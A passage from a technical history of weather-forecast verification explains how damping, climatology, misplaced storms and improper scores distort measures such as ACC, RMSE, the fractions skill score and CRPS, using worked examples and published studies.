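|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.720 |
| Everything multiplied by 0.64 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.590 |
| Small scales deleted | 0.894 | 0.716 | 0.520 |
| Small scales deleted, large scales multiplied by 0.8 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.488 |

Multiplying the remaining large scales by 0.8 lowers the MSE further, to 0.488, but does not change the ACC. The large-scale correlation is 0.8 in every row, so none of these changes improves the prediction of the large scales, and the small scales were never predicted.

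Deleting the small scales can improve a forecast's scores even when they contain some real information. If their correlation with the outcome were 0.2, the full forecast would have an ACC of 0.68, and deleting the small scales would raise it to 0.716. In this example, deletion raises ACC when the small-scale correlation is below about 0.38 and lowers MSE when it is below 0.5.

It is better to damp each scale according to how predictable it is. Let $v_j$ be the variance at scale $j$, the same in the forecast and the outcome, and let $\rho_j$ be the correlation between them at that scale. If the total variance is 1 and the forecaster multiplies scale $j$ by $k_j$, then

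$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_j k_j\,\rho_j\,v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j k_j^2\,v_j}}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ACC is highest when the factors $k_j$ are proportional to the correlations $\rho_j$. MSE is lowest when $k_j$ equals $\rho_j$. Both scores are therefore best at the same relative damping of large and small scales, and differ only in that ACC does not depend on the overall size of the anomalies. With a small-scale correlation of 0.2, the best factors for MSE are 0.8 for large scales and 0.2 for small scales, which give an ACC of 0.721.

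This is a problem for comparisons between linear and non-linear post-processing. A linear correction with a single slope for the whole map cannot raise ACC. A neural network can learn to damp small scales more than large ones, and could then score better on both ACC and RMSE without predicting either scale better. A linear correction with a separate slope for each scale could make the same gain, so it would be a fairer baseline.

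Ensemble means benefit in the same way. Bonavita and Geer cite work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who found that ensemble means owe their higher ACC and lower RMSE mainly to reduced noise. (Bonavita and Geer's own measure of the information lost through damping belongs to a later part of this history.)

### How climatology can create apparent skill

ACC also depends on the climatology that the forecaster subtracts. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary randomly around an average of $+\alpha$ on the first island and $-\alpha$ on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The best anyone can do is draw forecasts at random from each island's climatology. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When they pooled the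 islands, the forecasts appeared skillful on three common scores, and the apparent skill grew as $\alpha$ increased.

They did not test ACC, but a correlation responds similarly if the forecaster subtracts one average for both islands. The forecasts and outcomes then share a variance of $\alpha^2$ from the difference between the islands, and each also has its own random variance of 1. The pooled correlation is

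$$r=\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2},$$

which is 0.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.8 for $\alpha=2$. If the forecaster subtracts each island's own average, the correlation is zero, as it should be.

ACC normally uses a local climatology, which removes most of this false skill, but some can remain if the climatology is out of date or too coarse. Bonavita and Geer note that it is typically a monthly average. In a month when temperatures rise quickly, both the forecast and the outcome tend to be below that average at the start and above it at the end, by amounts that vary from place to place. Suppose the true anomalies have a correlation of 0.5, and an error in the climatology adds the same pattern, unrelated to those anomalies, to both maps. If that pattern has half the standard deviation of the true anomalies, the error raises ACC to the threshold, $(0.5+0.25)/(1+0.25)=0.6$.

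Radok and Brown (1993), in *Anomaly correlation and an alternative*, objected that subtracting the same climatic history from the forecast and the outcome mixes their direct correlation with each one's correlation with climate. They recommended partial correlation, which removes from each series the part explained by a linear relationship with climate.

Pooling can also give some places too much weight. In another of Hamill and Juras's experiments, forecasts for the first island were worthless, and forecasts for the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. When they tripled the standard deviation on the second island, the pooled scores moved towards the second island's scores. A pooled correlation would rise from 0.45 to $0.9\times9/(1+9)=0.81$, although the forecasts were no better on either island. A hemispheric ACC similarly gives most weight to regions with large anomalies, even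 after the usual correction for area.

The effect can be large with real data. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures the overlap between forecast and observed events after allowing for hits due to chance. The score was about 0.415 for the whole country, but only about 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rain frequencies, scored each group separately and averaged the results. They advise checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before using any score to compare models.

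### When the forecast signal is too weak

Most examples so far concern forecasts with too much activity for their correlation, but some seasonal forecasts may have too little. Seasonal forecasts predict averages over several months, such as the winter state of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO). The NAO is a contrast in air pressure between the north and south of that ocean, and it strongly affects European winters. For these forecasts, researchers calculate the correlation over many winters instead of over a map.

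The mean of a perfect ensemble should correlate equally well with the outcome and with a single member. In some seasonal forecasts, it appears to correlate better with the outcome. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, and measure it with the ratio of predictable components,

$$\mathrm{RPC}=\frac{\text{correlation of ensemble mean with outcome}}{\text{correlation of ensemble mean with a member}}.$$

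An RPC above 1 suggests that the real climate is more predictable than the model's own climate.

In *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, Bröcker and Bach (2025) built an artificial case in which the best possible forecast is known. The outcome has a variance of 1, and the best possible forecast of its mean has a correlation of 0.59 with it. The ensemble mean is this forecast scaled down to 60%. Rescaling doesn't change correlation, so the ensemble mean also has a correlation of 0.59 with the outcome. Its correlation with a member is 0.39, so the RPC is 1.52. The ensemble still passes the usual check on spread, because Bröcker and Bach set the spread to match the error of the mean.

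The fault is visible in the ensemble mean's activity, which is 0.35, whereas a true conditional mean with this correlation would have an activity of 0.59. Dividing the forecast anomalies by 0.6 corrects this and lowers the MSE from 0.71 to 0.65. Like Klein's inflation, this enlarges the anomalies, but only to the level the correlation justifies.

RPC uses only the ensemble mean. Bröcker and Bach generalised it to the whole distribution by comparing two skill scores, each measured against climatology. The first is the skill the forecast would have if outcomes were drawn from its own distribution. The second is the skill it could achieve against real outcomes after ideal recalibration. The ratio of the second to the first is above 1 when recalibration would give more skill than the forecast implies. They computed the ratio with the CRPS and, for a yes-or-no version of the forecast, with a logarithmic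 score.

They then applied all three statistics to ECMWF's 25-member seasonal forecasts of the winter NAO from 1981 to 2009. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals from resampling the data.

| Statistic | Artificial case with weak signal | Winter NAO |
|---|---|---|
| RPC | 1.54 (1.20 to 1.82) | 1.29 (−0.07 to 2.20) |
| Ratio based on CRPS | 1.17 (1.08 to 1.29) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.20) |
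| Ratio based on logarithmic score | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.36) | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.23) |

All three statistics detect the weak signal in the artificial case, which has 100 forecasts. For the NAO, every interval includes 1, so Bröcker and Bach found no evidence of a paradox in these data. They consider the CRPS result much clearer evidence than the RPC result that the real NAO is about as predictable as the model's. That seems a little strong, because although the CRPS ratio has a narrower interval, it also moves less when the signal is too weak, and its interval for the NAO still includes 1.17, the value from the artificial case. Fewer than thirty winters of data are probably not enough to rule out a substantial fault.

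## Misplaced storms and the double penalty, 1982 to 2008

Neither RMSE nor ACC measures whether a forecast map looks like real weather. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz called it desirable, and possibly essential, that a model's maps "should look like real weather maps", with moving weather systems of the proper strength.

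Lorenz studied ECMWF's forecasts of 500 hPa height for 100 consecutive days in the winter of 1980–81. At six days ahead, a forecaster could have achieved a lower RMSE than the model by issuing the climatological map plus a very weak random pattern. Lorenz saw this as a fault in the score, and doubted that any serious modeller would accept such maps as a replacement for the model's forecasts.

Lorenz's proposed remedy was to correct the variance of a forecast before scoring it. ECMWF stored each map as a set of coefficients for spherical harmonics, which are waves of different lengths on a globe. Lorenz replaced each forecast coefficient $X$ with $A+BX$, choosing $A$ and $B$ so that its mean and standard deviation over the 100 days matched those of the analyses. This is Klein's inflation, applied to scoring instead of forecasting. With equal means and variances, the MSE of a coefficient is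 $2s_o^2(1-r)$, so it depends on the forecast only through its correlation $r$ with the outcome. On this measure, the model beat climatology plus weak noise at every range up to ten days, because the correction enlarges the noise until it varies as much as real weather.

Correcting each coefficient separately also removes the benefit of smoothing. A Gaussian blur multiplies all waves of one length by the same positive factor, and Lorenz's correction cancels that factor. In the earlier two-scale example, a forecast with heavily damped small scales would return to its full-detail MSE of 0.72. (If the forecaster deletes the small scales entirely, there is nothing left to enlarge.)

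Lorenz's method for studying error growth inspired many later studies, which Magnusson (2026) reviews in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*. Agrawal and colleagues adopted Lorenz's standard for maps and proposed extending it to post-processed forecasts. Lorenz's corrected score still compares the forecast with the outcome point by point, so a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place can score very badly.

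### The double penalty on ten cells

In this example, a row of ten grid cells has an observed storm of value 10 in cell 5 and zero everywhere else. The table compares three forecasts that are zero outside cells 5 and 6.

| Forecast | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect storm, one cell away | 0 | 10 | 4.47 | −0.11 |
| No storm | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | undefined |
| Blurred storm | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.67 |

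The displaced storm produces an error of 10 in cell 5, where the forecast missed the storm, and another in cell 6, where it predicted a storm that did not occur. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The two errors give an RMSE of $\sqrt{200/10}=4.47$. A forecast of no storm has only the first error, and the blurred storm has two errors of 5, whose squares add up to 50. The same thing happens with rain maps. NSSL's *Precipitation forecast evaluations*, a teaching slide from the American severe storms laboratory, notes that a smooth, badly aligned forecast does better on most traditional scores than a detailed one with misplaced details.

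RMSE also does not depend on how far apart the two storms are once they no longer overlap. A forecast storm in cell 10 scores 4.47 as well, although most users would much prefer a near miss.

Suppose the real storm occurs in a given cell with probability $p$ and in some other cell otherwise. The best value for that cell is again the conditional mean, $10p$. Predicting a full-strength storm there gives an expected sum of squared errors of $200(1-p)$, against 100 for a forecast of no storm, so it scores better only if $p$ is above one half. This condition becomes harder to meet as grid cells shrink. A position error of 10 km usually leaves a storm in the right cell of a 36 km grid but puts it two or three cells away on a 4 km grid.

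### Finer grids and disappointing scores

By the late 1990s, forecasters could run regional models on grids fine enough for this to matter. In *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001) assessed two years of real-time forecasts from the University of Washington. They ran the MM5 model with grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km and interpolated its output to observing sites in western Washington State.

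Reducing the grid spacing from 36 to 12 km improved the forecasts of rain, temperature and wind. A further reduction to 4 km brought only minor gains for temperature and wind, and generally made the rain scores worse. Sea-level pressure forecasts barely improved with finer grids.

The double penalty does not fully explain the poor rain scores, because the 4 km model also predicted too much rain over windward slopes and mountain crests. Even so, the model appeared to improve forecasts of heavy rain on windward slopes. Mass and colleagues repeated the comparison using only periods when the forecast had placed the large weather systems relatively well. If misplaced large systems had been hiding the benefit of the 4 km grid, its skill should have risen most, but skill rose almost equally at all three resolutions. Smaller position errors could still have hidden some of the benefit.

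In *Ultra-High Resolution Simulations of the Columbia Gorge*, Sharp and Mass simulated a cold wind that blew through the gorge towards Portland in December 2000, using nested grids from 36 km down to 444 m. The simulation visibly improved with resolution, but the wind and temperature changed so abruptly at the edges of the flow that a slight error in timing or position could make the finest forecast look like a complete failure. Observing stations also covered only a handful of the hundreds of grid points within the flow.

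### Separating displacement from other errors

In 1995 Ross Hoffman and colleagues proposed measuring the misplacement directly. Their method moves the forecast field to where it best fits the outcome, and counts the resulting drop in error as displacement error. It then multiplies the moved field by the constant that fits best, and counts the further drop as amplitude error. The remaining error is called residual error. Here is the method applied to the ten cells, with forecasts moved by whole cells.

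| Forecast | Total MSE | Displacement | Amplitude | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm of 10, one cell away | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm of 5, one cell away | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Blurred storm, 5 in each cell | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No storm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The displaced storm has the largest total error, but shifting it to the right place would remove all of that error. Shifting the blurred storm or multiplying its values by a constant would not reduce its error.

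Du, Mullen and Sanders (2000), in *Removal of Distortion Error from an Ensemble Forecast*, applied the method to a 25-member ensemble forecast of rain from an American storm in December 1987. By 24 hours, the ensemble mean placed the centre of the rain about 400 km too far south-southwest and made its peak about twice the observed one. Displacement and amplitude together accounted for more than half of the total error. But the corrected mean was even smoother than the original, and it put a rain maximum in West Virginia, where little rain had fallen.

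The multiplier probably explains some of that smoothness. It is a regression slope, so it shrinks when the two patterns do not match, even if their overall rain amounts do. For hours 18 to 24, Du and colleagues obtained a multiplier of 0.38, although halving the forecast would have corrected the peak. Part of what the method counts as amplitude error may therefore be the familiar gain from damping.

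A single shift cannot correct a hemispheric forecast that puts one storm too far west and another too far north. Hoffman (1998), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis*, instead fitted displacements that varied smoothly from place to place, along with a smooth additive correction. The test forecast included the March 1993 "Superstorm" on the American east coast. At 60 hours, the forecast storm was too far west-northwest and about 30 hPa too shallow. The fitted distortion explained 74% of the error variance in sea-level pressure at 12 hours and 95% at 120 hours.

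The fit uses the outcome, and a flexible enough distortion can turn one weather map into a quite different one, so the high figure at 120 hours doesn't mean the five-day forecast was good. Hoffman also notes that at longer lead times, a forecast feature may have more than one plausible match in the observed map. Still, misplacement seems to be a large part of forecast error. *Unraveling positional and structural errors in numerical weather forecast models* (2021) reports a later decomposition in which misplaced features accounted for more than half of the error variance in every region and at every lead time studied, and errors in their structure for only about 25%.

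### The fractions skill score

Another approach is to give credit for near misses. Roberts and Lean, in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, published in 2008, quote a conclusion that Mass and colleagues had reached in 2002: grids finer than 10 to 15 km generally made forecasts more realistic without necessarily improving their scores significantly. They wanted to find the scale at which a finer model did become more skilful. Their fractions skill score (FSS) takes four steps:

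1. Choose a rain threshold, and mark each grid cell 1 if its rain reaches the threshold and 0 if not, in both the forecast and the radar observations.
2. Centre a square window on each cell and calculate the fraction of cells in it marked 1. Call this $M_i$ for the forecast and $O_i$ for the observations.
3. Calculate the MSE between the two sets of fractions.
4. Divide by the largest MSE those fractions could give if forecast and observed rain never overlapped, and subtract the result from 1.

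The formula is

$$\mathrm{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i (O_i-M_i)^2}{\sum_i O_i^2+\sum_i M_i^2}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. In the ten-cell row, with a threshold of 8 and a one-cell window, the displaced storm produces two squared errors of 1. Their sum equals the denominator of 2, so the FSS is 0. With a three-cell window, the observed fractions are ⅓ in cells 4 to 6 and the forecast fractions are ⅓ in cells 5 to 7. They differ only in cells 4 and 7, so the FSS is $1-(2/9)/(6/9)=2/3$.

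More generally, if the storm is misplaced by $D$ cells and the window is $n$ cells wide, with $n$ larger than $D$, the FSS is $1-D/n$. It reaches one half when the window is twice as wide as the displacement. Roberts and Lean found the same relationship for a narrow band of rain and used a score of about one half as their target for useful skill.

Roberts and Lean then tested the Met Office's model with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km, using 40 forecasts from ten days of showers and thunderstorms in the summers of 2003 and 2004. All the forecasts started from the 12 km model's state, so the comparison isolated the effect of resolution. To remove the effect of bias in rain amounts, they compared the wettest 5% of cells in each forecast with the wettest 5% in the radar data. The 1 km model reached the target with windows 65 km wide, while the 12 km model needed windows 84 km wide. The 4 km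 model was little better than the 12 km one. They point out that a comparison at the grid scale alone would have missed the benefit of the 1 km model, and might have made that model look worse.

The average hides large differences between days. On 27 April 2004, every model put the rain in the wrong place. The 1 km forecast did worse than a random one at scales up to about 85 km. It reached the target only at about 180 km, compared with 160 km for the 12 km forecast, so its extra detail did not help that day.

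The target itself has a weak justification. Roberts and Lean set it at $0.5+f/2$, where $f$ is the fraction of the area with rain above the threshold. They describe this as the grid-scale score of a forecast that gives the value $f$ everywhere. But their own formula gives such a forecast

$$1-\frac{f-f^2}{f+f^2}=\frac{2f}{1+f},$$

which is about 0.02 for $f=0.01$, not 0.505. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) also objects that the usual target has no obvious meaning and that forecasts below it can have considerable skill. It recommends comparing the FSS with that of a random forecast, calculated for the same window size. The rule about twice the displacement survives as geometry, but it doesn't tell a user whether a forecast is worth having.

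The choice of threshold can decide which forecast wins, as the ten cells show.

| Forecast | Threshold 8, one cell | Threshold 8, three cells | Threshold 4, one cell | Threshold 4, three cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect storm, one cell away | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Blurred storm | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

At a threshold of 8, the blurred forecast contains no storm and scores zero with any window. At a threshold of 4, it beats the sharp forecast with both windows. *Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026) found a similar reversal in simulations of rain over the Western Himalaya. It compared Kain–Fritsch and Tiedtke, two methods for representing clouds too small for the grid. Kain–Fritsch had the higher FSS at 20 mm a day with every window, but at 35 mm Tiedtke scored higher with windows at least three points wide. Kain–Fritsch produced too much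 heavy rain, which helped it detect 68% of the observed heavy rain, compared with 53% for Tiedtke, but lowered its FSS.

Wider windows also discard the detail that a fine grid provides. With the widest possible window, every cell has the same fraction, and a forecast with the right total area of rain scores 1 regardless of where the rain is. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) reports that small-scale noise can artificially raise the FSS of individual ensemble members at intermediate scales. Using the share of members above the threshold as the forecast value seemed to avoid this.

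### The power spectrum as a measure of blur

A power spectrum measures blur without comparing positions. It treats a map as a sum of waves of different lengths and gives the variance, or power, at each length. Blurring removes mostly short waves, so a blurred map has too little power at short wavelengths. Agrawal and colleagues later expressed the difference between two spectra as a single number, the log spectral distance. Some developers have since used spectra to train neural networks.

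The spectrum doesn't show where the waves have their peaks and troughs. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* uses coherence, the correlation between forecast and outcome at a given wavelength, to measure how well their waves line up. The earlier identity for MSE holds at each wavelength, with power in place of variance and coherence in place of $r$. The next table gives coherence and power, as a percentage of the observed power, for the ten cells, treating the row as a closed ring.

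| Wavelength (cells) | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced storm: power | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Displaced storm: coherence | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| Blurred storm: power | 90% | 65% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Blurred storm: coherence | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 | undefined |

The displaced storm has a perfect spectrum, and would still have one if it were five cells away. Its coherence is negative at the three shortest wavelengths, where its peaks fall closer to the observed troughs than to the observed peaks. The blurred storm loses most of its power at those wavelengths. The fraction of power it keeps at each wavelength is the square of its coherence (0.81² is about 65%, for example), which is the amount of damping that minimises MSE.

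Modellers can also adjust a spectrum without improving a forecast. Roberts and Lean chose the amount of artificial smoothing in their 4 km and 1 km models that gave the most acceptable wind spectra, which is sensible but doesn't put a storm in the right place. A forecaster could even repair the blurred storm's spectrum by adding random short waves, which would give the map realistic detail but raise the MSE and add no information about the storm.

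The sharpness of a field therefore can't be judged separately from the position of its features. A comparison of a linear correction with a neural network should include both power and coherence at each scale. If the network has less power at short wavelengths but the same coherence, it has only smoothed more. Higher coherence is better evidence of skill, because coherence doesn't change when all the waves of one length are multiplied by the same positive factor. But a network can also damp small features only where they are hard to predict, which can raise the coherence of the whole map without moving any storm closer to its true position.

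## Scoring whole distributions, 1950 to 2011

A forecaster who gives a probability for every possible outcome doesn't have to choose between a sharp map and a smooth one. These forecasts need a score that is best when forecasters state the distribution they believe. Statisticians and meteorologists worked out the theory of such scores between 1950 and 2011.

### Brier's score and hedging

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. They could then improve their scores by "hedging", which means forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts that would remove the temptation. If $p$ is the stated probability of rain, and $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, the Brier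 score is the average of $(p-x)^2$. (Brier's original version also added the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the result.)

Brier's example used ten real forecasts, and rain followed three of them. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

To see why hedging does not pay, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but states $p$. The expected Brier score is

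$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. If the score were the plain difference $|p-x|$ instead, the expected score would be

$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p=q+(1-2q)\,p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best probability to state is 0% or 100% unless $q$ is one half. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a linear score of 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. On the Brier score, the same forecaster expects 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%.

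The general property is called propriety. Let $S(F,y)$ be the penalty when the forecaster issues the distribution $F$ and the outcome is $y$. The score is proper if

$$\mathrm{E}_G\,S(G,Y)\le \mathrm{E}_G\,S(F,Y)$$

for all distributions $F$ and $G$, where $\mathrm{E}_G$ is the average over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $G$. So a forecaster who believes $G$ can't expect to gain by issuing anything else. The score is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Their report appeared as a journal paper in 2007.

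Proper scores also have a simple geometry. The best expected Brier score for a belief $q$ is $q(1-q)$, a curve that bulges upwards. For a fixed statement $p$, the expected score is a straight line in $q$ that touches this curve at $q=p$ and lies above it everywhere else. Other curves that bulge upwards give other proper scores in the same way. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result from McCarthy's 1956 proof for a finite number of outcomes to Gneiting and Raftery's complete version.

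Gneiting and Raftery showed that improper scores can favour overconfident forecasts, using 16,015 two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure from the University of Washington's five-member ensemble. The members were too close together, with a spread of only 2.13 hPa, while the ensemble mean had an RMSE of 3.30 hPa. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution around its mean, multiplied all the standard deviations by one constant, and looked for the constant that gave the best average score. For four proper scores, the best constant was above 1, which correctly widened the forecasts. For an improper score based on the probability density at the outcome, it was 0.05. For another, based on the probability of values within 1 hPa of the outcome, it was 0.02. Both improper scores have intuitive appeal, and forecasters had used the second to assess ensembles. But they favour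 forecasts with almost no uncertainty, because putting all the probability on the most likely value raises the expected score.

Converting a proper score into a skill score can also make it improper. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that the Brier skill score is not strictly safe from hedging if its climatology is calculated from the same outcomes used to evaluate the forecasts. The problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

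### Telling the forecaster what to forecast

A similar rule applies to single-valued forecasts. In 1985 Murphy and Daan argued that forecasters need a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the mean, and that the score should match it. Gneiting developed this into a general theory in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), which appeared in a journal in 2011. A score is consistent for the mean, the median or some other feature of a distribution if forecasting that feature gives the best expected score.

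Squared error is consistent for the mean, as the earlier formula $v+(m-a)^2$ shows, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Raising a forecast slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, so expected absolute error is lowest when half of the probability lies on each side.

At place 8 in the storm example, the five equally likely values are +5, +5, −15, −15 and −30, with a mean of −10 and a median of −15. The mean has the lower expected squared error (180, against 205 for the median), but the median has the lower expected absolute error (11 hPa, against 12 for the mean). The map of medians shows a flat trough of −15 at places 7, 8 and 9, which isn't a realistic storm either.

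Gneiting's simulation shows how a mismatch between forecast and score can mislead. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price whose distribution is very lopsided. The "statistician" knows how the price arises and gives its true conditional mean each day, the "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest mean squared error (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist), but the pessimist has the lowest mean absolute error (0.96, against 0.97 for the statistician). The optimist wins if the absolute error is divided by the forecast. If the statistician learns in advance that the score will be absolute error and gives the median instead, the statistician's mean absolute error falls to 0.86.

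Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must either disclose the score in advance or name the feature to be forecast. In post-processing, if one team fits a linear regression to squared error and another trains a neural network on absolute error, a comparison by RMSE favours the regression because it was fitted to squared error, not because it is linear. The two targets, the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error, are equal for a normal distribution but can differ greatly for rain or wind speed.

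### The continuous ranked probability score

Squared error is also a proper score for distributions, but not a strictly proper one. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* that it depends on a distribution only through its mean. A forecaster could halve or double the spread around the same mean without changing the RMSE.

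The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler published in 1976, uses the whole distribution. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $z$, the integrand is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. An equivalent form is

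$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathrm{E}\,|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}\,|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own it would reward a forecaster for putting all the probability on the median. The second term gives back half the average distance between two draws, and this credit for spread is just large enough to make honesty the best policy.

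At place 8, two draws from the five values differ by 14.4 hPa on average, so the credit is half that, 7.2 hPa. If the outcome is −15 hPa, the first term is 11 hPa and the CRPS is 3.8 hPa. If the outcome is −30 hPa, the CRPS is 12.8 hPa. The average CRPS over the five possible outcomes is 7.2 hPa, compared with 11 hPa for the best single value.

For a single-valued forecast, $X$ and $X'$ are always equal, so the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery therefore recommend it for directly comparing single-valued forecasts with distributions. The CRPS scores one quantity at one place, and scoring several places or variables at once requires further theory.

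### Correlation 0.6 again, now with distributions

Return to the forecast with a correlation of 0.6 and outcomes with a variance of 1. If everything follows normal distributions, the outcome varies around the damped forecast with a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$. Suppose the forecaster issues a normal distribution with this correct mean and a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between a draw and the outcome has variance $s^2+\sigma^2$, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The expected score is therefore

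$$\mathrm{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

| Forecast | Distance to outcome | Credit for spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.903 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Spread halved to 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.226 | 0.488 |
| Spread doubled to 1.6 | 1.427 | 0.903 | 0.525 |
| Climatological distribution | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
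| Damped single value | 0.638 | 0 | 0.638 |
| Single value with realistic activity | 0.714 | 0 | 0.714 |

The calibrated distribution comes first, as it must under a proper score. Halving its spread brings the draws closer to the outcome, but the credit for spread falls by more than the distance does. Doubling the spread earns more credit but adds even more distance, and the net penalty is about twice as large. Climatology is calibrated but doesn't use the forecast, so it comes fourth. The single values come last because they leave out the forecaster's uncertainty, and the one with realistic activity also has larger errors.

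The damped value contains information about the weather but has a worse CRPS than climatology. Giving it a standard deviation of 0.8 would lower its CRPS by 29%, from 0.638 to 0.451, without any new information. So when a neural network that produces distributions beats a single-valued linear regression on CRPS, the gain may come entirely from stating the uncertainty, and a fair comparison needs a linear baseline that also produces a distribution.

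### Sharpness subject to calibration

In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only half of the occasions with a stated probability of 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. Brier added that even well-calibrated forecasts are most useful when many of them are near 0% or 100%. The principle of Gneiting and colleagues, to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, extends this idea to continuous quantities.

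Forecasters usually check an ensemble's calibration with a rank histogram. They sort the members for each forecast, record how many lie below the outcome, and count how often each rank occurs. If an ensemble of $n$ members is calibrated, all $n+1$ ranks are equally likely and the histogram is flat. With 50 members, the outcome should fall outside the ensemble's range about twice in 51 forecasts. A U-shaped histogram often means the members are too close together, a humped one that they are too far apart, and a sloped one that they are biased. For a continuous distribution, forecasters instead plot the values of $F(y)$, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

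A forecast with serious faults can still produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues added two forecasters to their simulation, in which the outcome varies around a current state $\mu$ with a variance of 1. The "unfocused" forecaster knows $\mu$ but issues an equal mix of the correct distribution and one that is a unit too high or too low, at random. "Hamill's forecaster", named after the meteorologist who devised the example, picks at random among three distributions: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but too much spread. After 10,000 forecasts, all the histograms looked flat.

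| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Interval coverage doesn't distinguish these forecasters either, but interval width does. Width alone would be a poor guide, though. In the $r=0.6$ example, the distribution with half the correct spread has a 90% interval 1.3 units wide, compared with 2.6 for the calibrated one, but that interval contains the outcome only 59% of the time.

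An interval forecast can have the right coverage and the smallest average width without being the best forecast. Gneiting and Raftery compared 95% intervals for a simulated series whose uncertainty changed from step to step. Intervals from the true distribution at each step were 4.00 units wide on average, while those from another method were 3.79 units wide. Both covered the outcome 95% of the time, but the second method's intervals were narrower on average because it shrank them to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. The interval score, a proper score that adds a penalty for each miss to the width, was 9.55 for the true distribution's intervals and 10.64 for the other method's (lower is better).

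The principle therefore depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Gneiting and colleagues called the principle a conjecture and showed that forecasts meeting any one of their three definitions of calibration can be sharper than the ideal forecast. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, gave a partial answer with a stricter definition. It requires that, across all the occasions when a forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Among all the forecasts one can derive from a given forecast, the one recalibrated in this sense has the best expected score.

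### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

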